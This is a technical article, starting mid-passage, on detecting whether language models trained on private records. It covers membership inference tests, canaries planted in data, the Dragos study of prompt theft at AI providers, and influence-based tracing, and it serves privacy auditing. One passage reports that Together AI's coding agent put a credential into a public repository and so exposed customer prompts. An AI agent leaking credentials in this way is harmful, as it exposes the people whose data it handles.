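| Accuracy on the 64 held-out problems | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| Gap | 0.009 | 0.082 |
| AUC of a test using the loss on the reference solution | 0.491 | 0.494 |

After RL, the loss test could barely distinguish used problems from held-out ones, whereas two supervised passes over the same problems raised its AUC to 0.908. RL changed the model's loss on the reference solutions by almost the same amount for both groups. It also changed how strongly the model's internal states pushed it towards the reference solution, again with little difference between the groups.

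The growth in the accuracy gap from 0.009 to 0.082 is weaker evidence than it appears. More than half of the change came from a fall in accuracy on the held-out problems, and with only 64 problems in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final gap ran from 0.008 to 0.159. This single short run shows that a difference in behaviour can appear without a difference in loss, but it doesn't give a reliable size for the effect.

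More detailed feedback leaves clearer traces of the training data. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own attempt and a teacher model supplies probabilities for every next word, so a 500-token attempt gets 500 sets of feedback instead of one result. The teacher may also see a private reference answer that the student never sees. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen students trained this way on mathematics, medicine and code. They sampled new attempts and looked for words to which the student gave a higher probability than any of eight comparison models trained without the record being tested. Their test had an average AUC of 0.875, against 0.614 for the best existing test. The attacker must already have the private answer, but the student's attempts can still reveal, for example, that a hospital used a particular annotated case.

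### Text, use and skill

These experiments measure whether the model reproduces a task's text, whether it behaves in a way that shows the task was part of its training, and whether it becomes better at the task. Each of these can occur without the others.

The firm made an RL task from Dana's conversation, with the reset-button fix in the task's checker. Recovering the text would mean getting the model to write her description of error E7. Pappu and colleagues found that this is rare for RL prompts, though it did happen with Open-Reasoner-Zero. Barbero and colleagues measured a rise in the likelihood of the questions, which the model saw. This is consistent with the flat loss tests of Dai and colleagues, which measured the reference solutions, text the model never saw.

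Someone could tell that the firm used Dana's task in training without recovering any of its text, for example by noticing that the model's attempts at a diagnosis are unusually similar. This works best if training changed the model's behaviour on her task specifically, but works badly if the model could already produce the fix before training or if training improved its answers to all tickets like hers equally.

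The firm wanted the model to gain the skill, but here gaining it could also be the leak. If the model considers 64 plausible repairs, identifying the right one takes only six bits, which a few dozen pass/fail results can easily supply. Once the model finds the right repair, training reinforces it, and the model may then tell any customer who reports error E7 to hold the reset button. The information limit protects long random strings much better than short secrets that a model can find by trial and error.

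A model can also gain skills from another model's training data without seeing exact copies of it. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with RL on 57,000 public problems, had it generate new problems, and filtered these down to 57,000. A fresh model trained on the generated problems performed about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks. If few of the generated problems matched the originals word for word, a search for copied text would miss most of what the second model gained.

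### Agent rollouts that contain private files

Developers usually exclude the tool results in a rollout, such as the contents of a customer file, from the loss. They do this with a mask, a list that assigns 1 to each token the model wrote and 0 to each token it received. *What Broke & Why* gives this rule for supervised training on agent runs and warns that a model trained without the mask learns to invent tool results instead of calling the tool. *VerlTool* (2025) explains that in RL, text the model didn't write can also make training unstable. The mask also matters for privacy. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which describes an agent that queries databases, says that without the mask, training would reward the model for memorising rows.

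The model still reads the masked text, as it reads the prompt in supervised fine-tuning, and what it does next may matter more. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails that each contained a secret four-digit code. When the code was visible in the masked input, the model could copy it into its answer, and it later recalled little without the input, even after many repetitions. When the input hid the code but the answer contained it, the model had to learn the code, and later recall could become reliable.

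The same difference could arise in agent training. If an agent reads Dana's number in a ticket and copies it into a booking form, the number is in context, so the model has little need to memorise it. But developers sometimes shorten long rollouts by cutting old tool results. If they cut the ticket and keep the form, they train the model to produce her number without its source in context. Removing personal details only from the tool results would create the same problem. This is an inference from supervised training, and RL may behave differently.

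Some developers now deliberately train on the tool text. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added a second loss to agent RL:

total loss = RL loss on the model's actions + λ × prediction loss on the terminal's output

The terminal's output can include file listings, logs and configuration files. With λ at 0.05, the combined method roughly doubled success on a public set of terminal tasks, from 2.70 to 5.17 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.17 to 10.79 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model, which gives developers a good reason to adopt it. The combined method also greatly improved the models' predictions of terminal output, including in sessions from another model, while ordinary GRPO barely changed them.

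Better prediction in new sessions shows that the models learned how terminals behave, not that they memorised files. But the researchers also found that their models memorised the training software's fixed warning messages within about 60 steps, so they left those messages out of the loss. A private file could also recur often. The method made 16 attempts at each task, so if every attempt opened the same customer file, a single pass would train the model on that file 16 times. The small λ and the use of one batch for all 16 attempts would weaken the effect of this repetition by an unknown amount.

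Related methods use tool text in other ways. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) reports that models trained to predict terminal output in the supervised stage before RL got better at predicting error lines and other variable text, not only the fixed header on each result. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces the usual loss on tool text with 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token. With this loss, tokens that the model finds very unlikely affect training much less, and tokens it already predicts confidently have almost no effect. The loss might therefore slow the memorisation of random strings such as account numbers, although its purpose is to stop noisy text from dominating training.

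None of these experiments planted private records in an agent's files and then tried to extract them from the trained model. The closest evidence on long records comes from *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which reports tests on robot models trained to imitate demonstrations. Adding up the evidence from every step of a demonstration gave AUCs at or very near 1, much better than testing single steps. Long agent rollouts might be equally recognisable, but the robots learned from fixed demonstrations, whereas an RL agent generates different attempts each time.

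A direct test would put invented customer records in the files that an agent opens during RL, and keep similar records out of other files for comparison. The researchers would train with and without the mask, vary whether the agent copies the records into its actions, and include tasks that the agent always fails. They would then have to run the agent without access to the files, because RL can make an agent disclose more of what it is currently reading, and a test that left the files in place could mistake this for memory. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) found such an increase in research agents rewarded only for completing their tasks. Until someone runs this experiment, the low rates for short coding and mathematics prompts are weak grounds for assuming that a customer file in a long rollout is safe.

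## Statistical tests and planted canaries

The researchers in these experiments chose the training records, so they knew what to look for. Dana doesn't know whether the firm trained a model on her ticket, and the model may never repeat any of it. She can still test whether the model assigns her text a higher probability than it would have without the ticket. The comparison is hard because nobody can show her the model the firm would have built without it.

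### From a single loss to a likelihood ratio

The simplest membership test measures the model's loss on the ticket and flags the ticket as likely training data if the loss falls below a threshold. Training lowers a model's loss on its training records, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. But loss also depends on the text. "Please call me back as soon as you can" has a low loss in almost any model, while a long complaint full of part numbers may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it.

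Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, describe several corrections for this. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression, because repetitive text compresses well and is also easy to predict. Another, called Min-K%, averages the loss over only the tokens that the model found least likely, so that stock phrases don't dilute the result. A third uses a second model as a reference:

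score = reference model's loss on the ticket − target model's loss on the ticket

A stock phrase scores near zero because both models predict it easily. A high score means that the target predicts the ticket better than the reference does, which suggests that the target was trained on the ticket if the two models are otherwise similar.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) uses many reference models instead of one. As JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* explains, it builds on "shadow models", which researchers at Cornell introduced in 2017 and which imitate the model under test. The tester trains hundreds of them, some with Dana's ticket in the data and some without, and measures each one's loss on the ticket. The losses form two bell curves, and the test compares their heights at the loss of the firm's actual model:

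ratio = (height of the "with" curve) / (height of the "without" curve)

Suppose the models trained with Dana's ticket have an average loss of 2.1 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the models trained without it average 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The firm's model has a loss of 2.2. The two curves have heights of 2.42 and 0.27 at 2.2, so this loss is about nine times as likely if the firm used the ticket. A second ticket only asks for a call back. Models trained with it average 1.20 and models trained without it average 1.25, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the firm's model has a loss of 1.20. The simple loss test would flag this ticket instead of Dana's because its loss is far lower, but the ratio is only 1.13, which is almost no evidence that the firm used it.

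LiRA usually reduces a record to its average loss, which discards information. JetBrains describes a study that modelled the losses of individual tokens, including how they vary together, and found up to 87.5 times more memorisation. Both versions require data similar to the target model's training data and a lot of computing power.

### What an alarm is worth

Two rates describe such a test's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of records in the training data (members) that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of records outside it (non-members) that the test flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a record raises both rates, so neither means much without the other.

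Suppose that a test catches 20 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and that one candidate in a hundred is a member. Among 10,000 candidates there are 100 members, of which the test flags 20. It also flags 1 per cent of the 9,900 non-members, or 99. Only 20 of the 119 alarms are right, about 17 per cent. In general, if m is the share of candidates that are members,

share of alarms that are right = (m × TPR) / (m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR)

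where TPR and FPR are the two rates. The same test would be right in 95 per cent of its alarms if half the candidates were members, as in most published experiments. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent while still catching 20 per cent of members would make 67 per cent of the alarms right in the original example. That is why researchers now report how many members a test catches at very low false positive rates, as Liu and colleagues did for RL tasks.

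Average accuracy can hide a leak that affects only a few people. Suppose two tests are run on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The first identifies 20 members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, so its accuracy is 50.5 per cent. The second is right about 60 per cent of the members and 60 per cent of the non-members. The second test is more accurate, but if one candidate in a hundred is a member, fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates it flags are members. The first test fully reveals the membership of 20 people. The AUC has a similar weakness because it averages over all thresholds, including those that produce too many false alarms to be useful.

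### The objection about comparison sets

All these calculations assume that the tester knows the false positive rate. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that an outsider normally can't know this rate.

1. To accuse the firm, Dana has to show that an alarm would be unlikely if the firm had not trained on her ticket.
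2. That probability concerns models built like the firm's model but without her ticket. She can't build them, because she lacks the firm's other training data and usually the computing power.
3. Testers therefore take other texts that they believe the model never trained on, and count how often the test flags those.
4. This count stands in for the missing probability only if Dana's ticket and the other texts would get similar scores from a model that trained on none of them.
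5. The texts most certain to be absent are those written after the model's training ended, and these differ from older texts in their dates, subjects and style.
6. A low rate of alarms on the newer texts may therefore show only that the test can tell old text from new.

Two studies from 2024 give strong evidence for the last two steps. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues tested the Pythia models on members and non-members from the same collection, and most tests did barely better than guessing. They found that earlier successes came partly from using non-members written later than the members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr guessed membership from the texts alone, for example by looking for mentions of recent dates. This beat the best membership tests on eight published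 test sets. Guessing without using the model can't detect what the model trained on, so high scores on those sets are not evidence that a membership test can.

Dana might try to avoid the date problem by having a language model paraphrase her ticket and checking whether the firm's model prefers the original, but this would introduce a difference in authorship. People and language models write differently, and the firm's model might prefer either style whether or not it was trained on her ticket.

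### What stronger tests and fine-tuned models change

The poor results on Pythia could mean that pretrained models keep little trace of individual records, or that the tests were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, along with the reference models that LiRA needs. They chose each model's training records at random, so members and non-members couldn't differ systematically in date or style. LiRA did better than guessing, which shows that the models keep some trace of individual records, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings.

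This answers the claim that membership tests detect only dates. But it doesn't help someone make an accusation, since the design depended on the researchers controlling how every model was trained. Dana has one finished model and had no say in how the firm built it.

Membership is easier to detect for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data. JetBrains notes that pretraining makes very few passes over an enormous dataset, while fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small one, so each record leaves a stronger trace. The high membership scores that Hou and colleagues found after full fine-tuning fit this explanation. The model from before fine-tuning is also often public, and it makes a good reference because it has the same general abilities but has never trained on the private data.

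JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, uses that earlier model in a test called EZ-MIA. It looks only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong, on the reasoning that both models already give high probabilities to the easy tokens. Fine-tuning may raise the probability of the true token at such a position without making it the top choice. The test adds up the rises and the falls relative to the earlier model and divides one by the other:

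score = total rise at wrong positions / total fall at wrong positions

If the log probabilities in Dana's ticket rise by 2.5 in total and fall by 0.5, the score is the ratio of the two, 5. A ticket the firm never used might have rises of 1.0 and falls of 0.8, for a score of 1.25. The test needs one pass through each model and no shadow models. JetBrains reports that, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the test detected up to nine times as many members as common alternatives did.

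The score still needs a threshold. Fine-tuning on heat-pump tickets makes all heat-pump tickets more predictable, including unused ones, so a score of 5 means little until someone knows how unused tickets score. The firm can find out by withholding a random tenth of its tickets from training. These would have the same mix of dates, products and customers as the rest, which removes the main objection for a firm that audits itself. The firm should keep each customer's tickets on the same side of the split, because a held-out ticket isn't a proper non-member if a nearly identical one was used in training. If Dana runs the test herself, she has no held-out tickets to compare against, and her letters to other companies are a poor substitute.

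### Training a copy of the model to reconstruct a text

All the tests so far examine the model without changing it. In February 2026, Yin and colleagues released the Active Data Reconstruction Attack (ADRA), which instead trains a copy of the model, on the theory that the weights may hold traces of a text that don't appear in the model's ordinary probabilities.

The tester splits a candidate text into an opening and an ending. The copy receives the opening and writes several continuations, and a program scores how closely each one resembles the true ending, for example by the share of the ending's distinct tokens it contains or by the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both in the same order. RL then makes the higher-scoring continuations more likely. After several rounds, the tester samples new continuations and measures how closely they resemble the ending. If the original model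 trained on the text, the copy should learn to reproduce the ending more easily.

The obvious danger is that the reward teaches the copy the ending, whether or not the original model ever trained on it. To limit this, the program mixes the true ending with distractors, which are endings taken from other candidates, and rewards the best match with any of them:

reward = max[ similarity to the true ending, similarity to distractor 1, similarity to distractor 2, … ]

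A copy with some trace of Dana's ticket should favour its true ending over the distractors more than a copy without one. A second version, ADRA+, first runs an ordinary loss-based test and turns the result into p, an estimate of the probability that the text is a member. The reward is p times the best match among all the endings, including the true one, plus (1 − p) times the best match among the distractors alone. The true ending therefore counts for more when the text already looks like a member. This can strengthen a real signal, but it also carries any mistake in the first test into the second.

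The AUCs below are for original texts, not paraphrases.

| Test set and model | How non-members differ from members | Loss | Min-K%++ | Sampling without training | ADRA | ADRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA, Llama-2-7B | From books published after 2023 | 0.606 | 0.596 | 0.736 | 0.762 | 0.784 |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard, Qwen2-7B | Other versions of the same Wikipedia articles | 0.457 | 0.506 | 0.543 | 0.591 | 0.606 |
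| Scientific papers, Olmo3-7B | Later papers | 0.711 | 0.374 | 0.815 | 0.918 | 0.924 |

ADRA+ did best on every set, but the comparison-set objection applies to the size of its scores. Its lowest AUC is for the Wikipedia set, whose makers tried to minimise differences caused by date, and its highest is for the papers, where every non-member is newer than the collection the model trained on. The Min-K%++ score for the papers is also a warning sign because it is well below chance, which means the test tended to rank the unused papers above the used ones. That ranking is hard to explain by memorisation but could come from a difference in subject or style.

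The same problem affects one of the post-training experiments. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on problems from a mathematics competition, the AIME, using problems from 2021 to 2024 as members and problems from 2025 as non-members. ADRA+ had an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.783 for Min-K%++. The model did train on the members, so some of the signal is presumably real, but the test could also pick up differences between the years. Running the method on the model from before that fine-tuning would show how much those differences matter, because an AUC well above 0.5 there couldn't come from the fine-tuning. For another set, the researchers divided olympiad problems at random, which is the better design. They report that their methods beat earlier tests in all the settings they studied.

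In a distillation experiment, ADRA distinguished reasoning traces used in training from other traces with an AUC of 0.984. The traces came from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the model was trained on only one teacher's traces. The near-perfect score may therefore mean that the test detected the teacher's style. That would be useful to a company that suspects a competitor of copying its model, but it wouldn't show that a particular conversation was in the training data.

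ADRA requires the model's weights, so it suits a developer's own audit or an outsider's test of an open model. A firm that already holds out random tickets can use it to look for traces that a loss test misses. Dana, who can only chat with the model, can't use it.

### Planting a random record

An outsider can avoid the comparison-set problem by preparing before training. Suppose the heat-pump firm sends its tickets to a contractor for a software project and wants to know whether the contractor later trains a model on them. The firm writes 1,000 versions of an invented ticket that differ only in a random code. It picks one at random to put among the real tickets and keeps the other 999 private.

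When the contractor releases a model, the firm measures the probability that the model assigns to each of the 1,000 versions and ranks them. If the contractor never used the tickets, the firm's choice of version can't have affected the model, so the chosen version is equally likely to have any rank, and its chance of coming first is exactly 1/1,000. The firm doesn't need to know anything about the contractor's other data or how the model works, because the versions not drawn in the lottery serve as the comparison set. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend tests of this kind for the same reason.

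The guarantee depends on how carefully the firm handles the random choice of canary. The firm must keep the other versions out of every dataset, and it should deposit a commitment to its choice before training, or the contractor could object that it chose afterwards. It must also report every test it runs, because if 1,000 companies each test a model that wasn't trained on their canary, about one of them will see its canary rank first by chance.

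A single canary may leave too faint a trace to rank first, so the firm can plant several, each drawn at random from its own list. Suppose it plants ten and six rank in the top tenth of their lists, though not necessarily first. If the model wasn't trained on the canaries, each has a one in ten chance of ranking that high, and the chance that six or more do is about one in 6,800.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced a measure of this ranking, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2019):

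exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

| Rank among 1,000 | Exposure | Chance of this rank or better without training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.97 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 6.64 | 1% |
| 100 | 3.32 | 10% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 50% |

If a model was not trained on the canary, the probability of reaching a given exposure or higher by luck is 2 to the power of minus that exposure. The probability is one half for an exposure of 1, and it halves with each additional unit.

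Testers can use exposure to measure extraction as well as membership. For a ten-digit phone number, the highest possible exposure is 33.2. At that level, the model rates the true number as more likely than any other, which meets the strict definition of extractability that Szep and colleagues use. Ranking all ten billion numbers with a large model would take too long, so testers estimate the rank from a sample. A canary that ranks above 999 alternatives has an exposure of 9.97, which is good evidence that the model trained on it. But millions of other numbers could still rank higher, and the model might never produce the canary in conversation.

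A high exposure shows that the planted record influenced the model. It does not show that Dana's ticket did, even if both were in the same file, because a filter may have removed hers. It also does not measure how well the model memorized ordinary tickets, since a random code may be easier or harder to memorize than a customer's description of a noise. Canaries are therefore much better for testing whether a developer used a dataset than for measuring what the model retained about each person in it.

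### Canaries that filtering, deduplication or rewriting removes

If a canary ranks 500th, the contractor may never have used the tickets, or may have used them after its software removed the canary.

Filters are the most likely cause. Many developers delete text that a small model predicts very poorly, and a string such as "qz81-vv07-kk3" looks like a data error. Tools that remove personal details also search for text that looks like phone numbers and passwords, which are among the most natural canaries to plant. The firm can make its canary less conspicuous by writing a plausible ticket with three blanks and filling them with a surname, a street and a type of noise, each drawn at random from ten choices. This gives 1,000 possible versions. The model may assign higher probability to common surnames, which could push an unusual planted name down the ranking. But because the planted version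 is drawn at random, a model that wasn't trained on it still has only a 1/1,000 chance of ranking it first. To lose less statistical power, the firm could rank the versions by how much their probability rose relative to an earlier model, as long as it chooses this rule before looking at the results.

Repetition makes canaries easier to detect, but deduplication removes repeated text. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted "trap" sentences in books that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on. They couldn't detect medium-length sentences that appeared 100 times, while longer ones that appeared 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. Standard exact deduplication would have reduced those thousand copies to one, but changing a few words in each copy prevents this. In a follow-up, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found that such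 changes weakened detection only slightly, though a tool that also removes near-duplicates could still catch the altered copies.

Those figures are for pretraining. The experiment by Noor and colleagues showed that fine-tuning needs fewer copies. A ranking test also needs less memorisation than extraction does, because a detail that the model never produces could still rank tenth among a thousand.

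Synthetic data is harder to detect. If the contractor has a language model rewrite the tickets as sample conversations and trains only on those, the random code will probably disappear along with the original wording. Ranking the 1,000 versions would then show no sign of the firm's data, even though the new model depends on it. Model C in the lineage example is such a case.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied a related case in which a developer fine-tunes a model on private records, uses it to generate synthetic text, and releases only that text. They could infer from the synthetic text, more accurately than by guessing, whether a record was in the fine-tuning data. The most unusual canaries are the easiest to detect in the fine-tuned model itself, but they worked badly here because a model asked for typical support conversations is unlikely to write anything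 like a string of random characters. Canaries that opened with ordinary text and ended in improbable text worked better, because the ordinary opening makes the model more likely to generate similar text and the improbable ending then leaves a recognisable trace in the output.

The firm could plant a fact instead of a string. It could invent a harmless fault code and pick its cause at random from 1,000 equally plausible ones. A rewriting model would change the sentences but might keep the code and its cause, and the firm could then check whether the contractor's model ranks that cause first. The lottery works as well for facts as for strings. A real customer might read the invented advice, so the code must be one that no heat pump can display.

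For RL tasks the firm would also need a different score, because training on a task may change how a model attempts it without changing the probability of the planted text. If the contractor trained with differential privacy, which limits how well any membership test can work, a single canary should be very hard to detect.

### Canaries in prompts: the Dragos study

Canaries can also show who reads a prompt, before any training happens. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, with unique secrets planted in each. The company published the results on 19 November. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, stolen prompts, and ignored Zero Data Retention settings, under which a provider promises not to store a customer's prompts.

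The secrets were web links and access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the keys worked but opened only empty accounts in which Dragos logged every action. Each secret existed in only one place, so when somebody used it, the researchers could identify the prompt, the model, the privacy setting and the router (the service that had passed the request on). This test doesn't require ranking a thousand alternatives, because nobody could plausibly guess such a key.

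In the largest breach, the researchers sent a couple of hundred keys to one provider during a few short windows in late October, each key in a single request. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the thief stole every request from those windows. The thief tried some keys within hours, listed the accounts' storage, searched for more credentials and tried to add new users. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the Zero Data Retention setting. None of the three providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them.

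Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace for access to AI models, sellers offered the lowest prices, turned on logging and collected what customers sent. One person, apparently on a home connection in France, manually tried to log in with passwords from two prompts. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or Zero Data Retention. Prompts sent to American companies hosting the lab's models triggered the same fetching.

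These events suggest that the keys leaked through the providers' handling of prompts rather than through memorisation by the models. For a model to leak a key, the provider would have had to train on the prompt and release the new model, and the thief would have had to extract a random string that appeared once, all within hours. Some of the stolen keys also came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. KBY Technologies reports that Dragos took this as a sign that the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the provider's system. No provider has confirmed this interpretation.

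One link took longer to surface, appearing 24 days after the researchers sent it in a prompt to the Chinese lab's models. Someone posted it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so, as The Hacker News notes, whoever posted it must have been reading a stored copy of the whole prompt.

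Two companies have since described mechanisms that fit this explanation. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax blamed its security monitoring, which extracted links from some requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax says it has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. Together AI's *Security event* discloses a leak of prompts from June and July 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company's coding agent had put a credential into a public code repository, which gave access to a private collection of prompt samples kept for testing. The material taken included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Dragos has not named its three breached providers,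 so it is unclear whether Together AI is one of them.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the service found no breach of its own systems, removed three providers, and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 model endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter now plans to run similar canary tests continuously.

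Someone who uses a planted AWS key has read the prompt and acted on it. A fetch of a planted link shows only that some system processed the prompt, possibly an automatic scanner that no person ever looks at. If a planted secret goes untouched, the provider may have deleted the prompt or stored it where no thief or scanner has reached it.

A provider that kept the prompts could also train on them later, and a stolen key is no evidence of whether it did. Dragos could test for this by generating many links that it never sends to anyone and checking whether a provider's next model ranks the planted links above them. Because each planted link went out in only one prompt, the test would probably have to combine many links to detect anything. It would work better if the researchers repeated some of the links across hundreds of prompts from the start.

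## Tracing an output back to training data

When a customer support model gives a stranger an answer that looks private, the firm needs to find the training record behind it. The firm can search its training data for the answer's wording, or estimate how much less likely the answer would have been without each record. These two methods often find different records.

### Searching for the answer's words

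*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the Olmo models. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the tool searches all 3.2 billion training documents, or about 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool uses an index called a suffix array, because scanning that much text for every phrase in an answer would take far too long. Each position in the training text marks the start of a passage that runs to the end of the text. The array lists all these passages in sorted order, so passages with the same opening words are next to each other. A program can then find a phrase by halving the remaining range about 40 times.

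For each position in the answer, the tool looks up the text from there to the answer's end. The training data almost never contains all of that text, but the lookup finds where it would belong in sorted order. One of the two neighbouring passages shares the longest opening with the text, so a single lookup gives the longest match from that position. The tool then discards any match that lies inside a longer one and doesn't let matches run past the end of a sentence.

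Most of the remaining spans are ordinary phrases. To find the distinctive ones, the tool calculates

span score = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

where p is each token's share of the training data. Long spans with rare words score lowest. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring spans, one for every 20 tokens in the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts the words a document shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. Here the query is the user's prompt plus the answer. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the spans and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average, for answers of about 458 tokens.

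The index includes 1.7 million post-training documents from the supervised, preference and RLVR datasets. In one example, OLMo solved a 2024 competition problem, and the tool found a line of OLMo's calculation word for word in the post-training data. The index covers published datasets, so it presumably leaves out the rollouts the model generated during RL.

### What a match shows

A match proves that the training data contains those words, but not that the model learned them from the matching document. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as causes, and Ai2's Hanna Hajishirzi told GeekWire when the tool launched, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause." For example, Ai2 found the sum 36 + 59 and its answer several times in the training data, but a model that had learned to add would also write 95.

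Common phrases produce many coincidental matches. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself and then running the tool on the result. The tool matched "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about somebody else, and none of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with him.

A shared public source can also produce a long, distinctive match. Suppose Dana's ticket and 39 public pages all quote the same sentence from the pump's manual, and the model repeats it. The tool shows ten of the 40 documents, chosen at random, so there is a one in four chance that her ticket is among them. Somebody who sees it might wrongly conclude that the model leaked the ticket.

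Small changes in wording can hide the true source of an output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. The tool did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did.

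### Estimating a record's influence

Influence compares the actual model with one that nobody has built. For an answer y to a prompt q, the influence of a record z is

influence(z) = log π(y | q) − log π₋z(y | q)

where π₋z is the model that the same training would have produced without z. An influence of 0.69 means that the record doubled the answer's probability. The counterfactual definition of memorisation makes the same comparison, with the record itself as the output.

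Because retraining for every record is too expensive, researchers estimate influence from gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text shows how that loss responds to a small change in each weight. If the firm removed z from N training records, the final weights would shift by roughly (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z), where H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying this shift by the answer's own gradient gives the change in the answer's loss:

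influence(z) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For example, a model might have only two weights, with curvatures of 10 and 0.5. The answer's gradient is (3, 1), ticket A's is (2, 0) and ticket B's is (0, 2). If we ignore the factor 1/N, A scores 6 and B scores 2 without the Hessian. With the Hessian, A scores 6/10 = 0.6 and B scores 2/0.5 = 4. The other training records tightly constrain the first weight, so removing A hardly changes it.

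A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to compute, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a single lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore interpret their estimates more narrowly, as how the weights would respond to a record while staying close to their current values and behaviour. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) adds that estimates made from the final model can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

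### Traceprop: logging gradients during training

Most tools compute every record's gradient in a separate pass after training. Training already computes these gradients and then discards them. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026), released in September, saves a compressed copy of each one during training, with a reference to its source file. In the same pass, it collects the statistics it needs to approximate the Hessian. If someone later questions an answer, the firm computes that answer's gradient and compares it with the stored ones.

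The usual accuracy test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data, add up the influence scores of the records in each subset, and check how well the totals predict the retrained models' outputs. A perfect LDS is 1, and random influence scores give about 0. The table compares Traceprop with the best configuration of LogIX, an existing tool.

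| Test | Traceprop | LogIX |
|---|---|---|
| Added training time, 1-billion-parameter model | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Added training time, 6.9-billion-parameter model | 11.3% | 27.0% |
| LDS, small model trained from scratch | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| LDS, pretrained model with 160 million parameters | 0.070 | 0.065 |

The last row is closest to what the heat-pump firm does, but its scores were too close to noise to tell the methods apart. Nautival suggests that a pretrained model relies on what it already knows and barely depends on any single fine-tuning record. Tests on the two larger models measured only resource use, because measuring LDS would have required retraining them hundreds of times. In another test, ranking training records by gradient size found wrong labels as well as Traceprop did. Traceprop can compute influence scores with few resources, but nobody has shown that the scores are accurate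 for a fine-tuned language model.

A random phone number may be easier to trace than these tests suggest. If the number appears only in Dana's ticket, no other record can make the model more likely to produce it, so removing the ticket should make any answer containing the number much less likely.

Results for public facts are mixed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences for facts that only the full model had learned. At best, 35 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves. With one method on Wikipedia, 66 per cent mentioned only one, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such sentences may have helped the model, but they don't state the fact. The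 researchers warn that such errors could lead to unwarranted blame.

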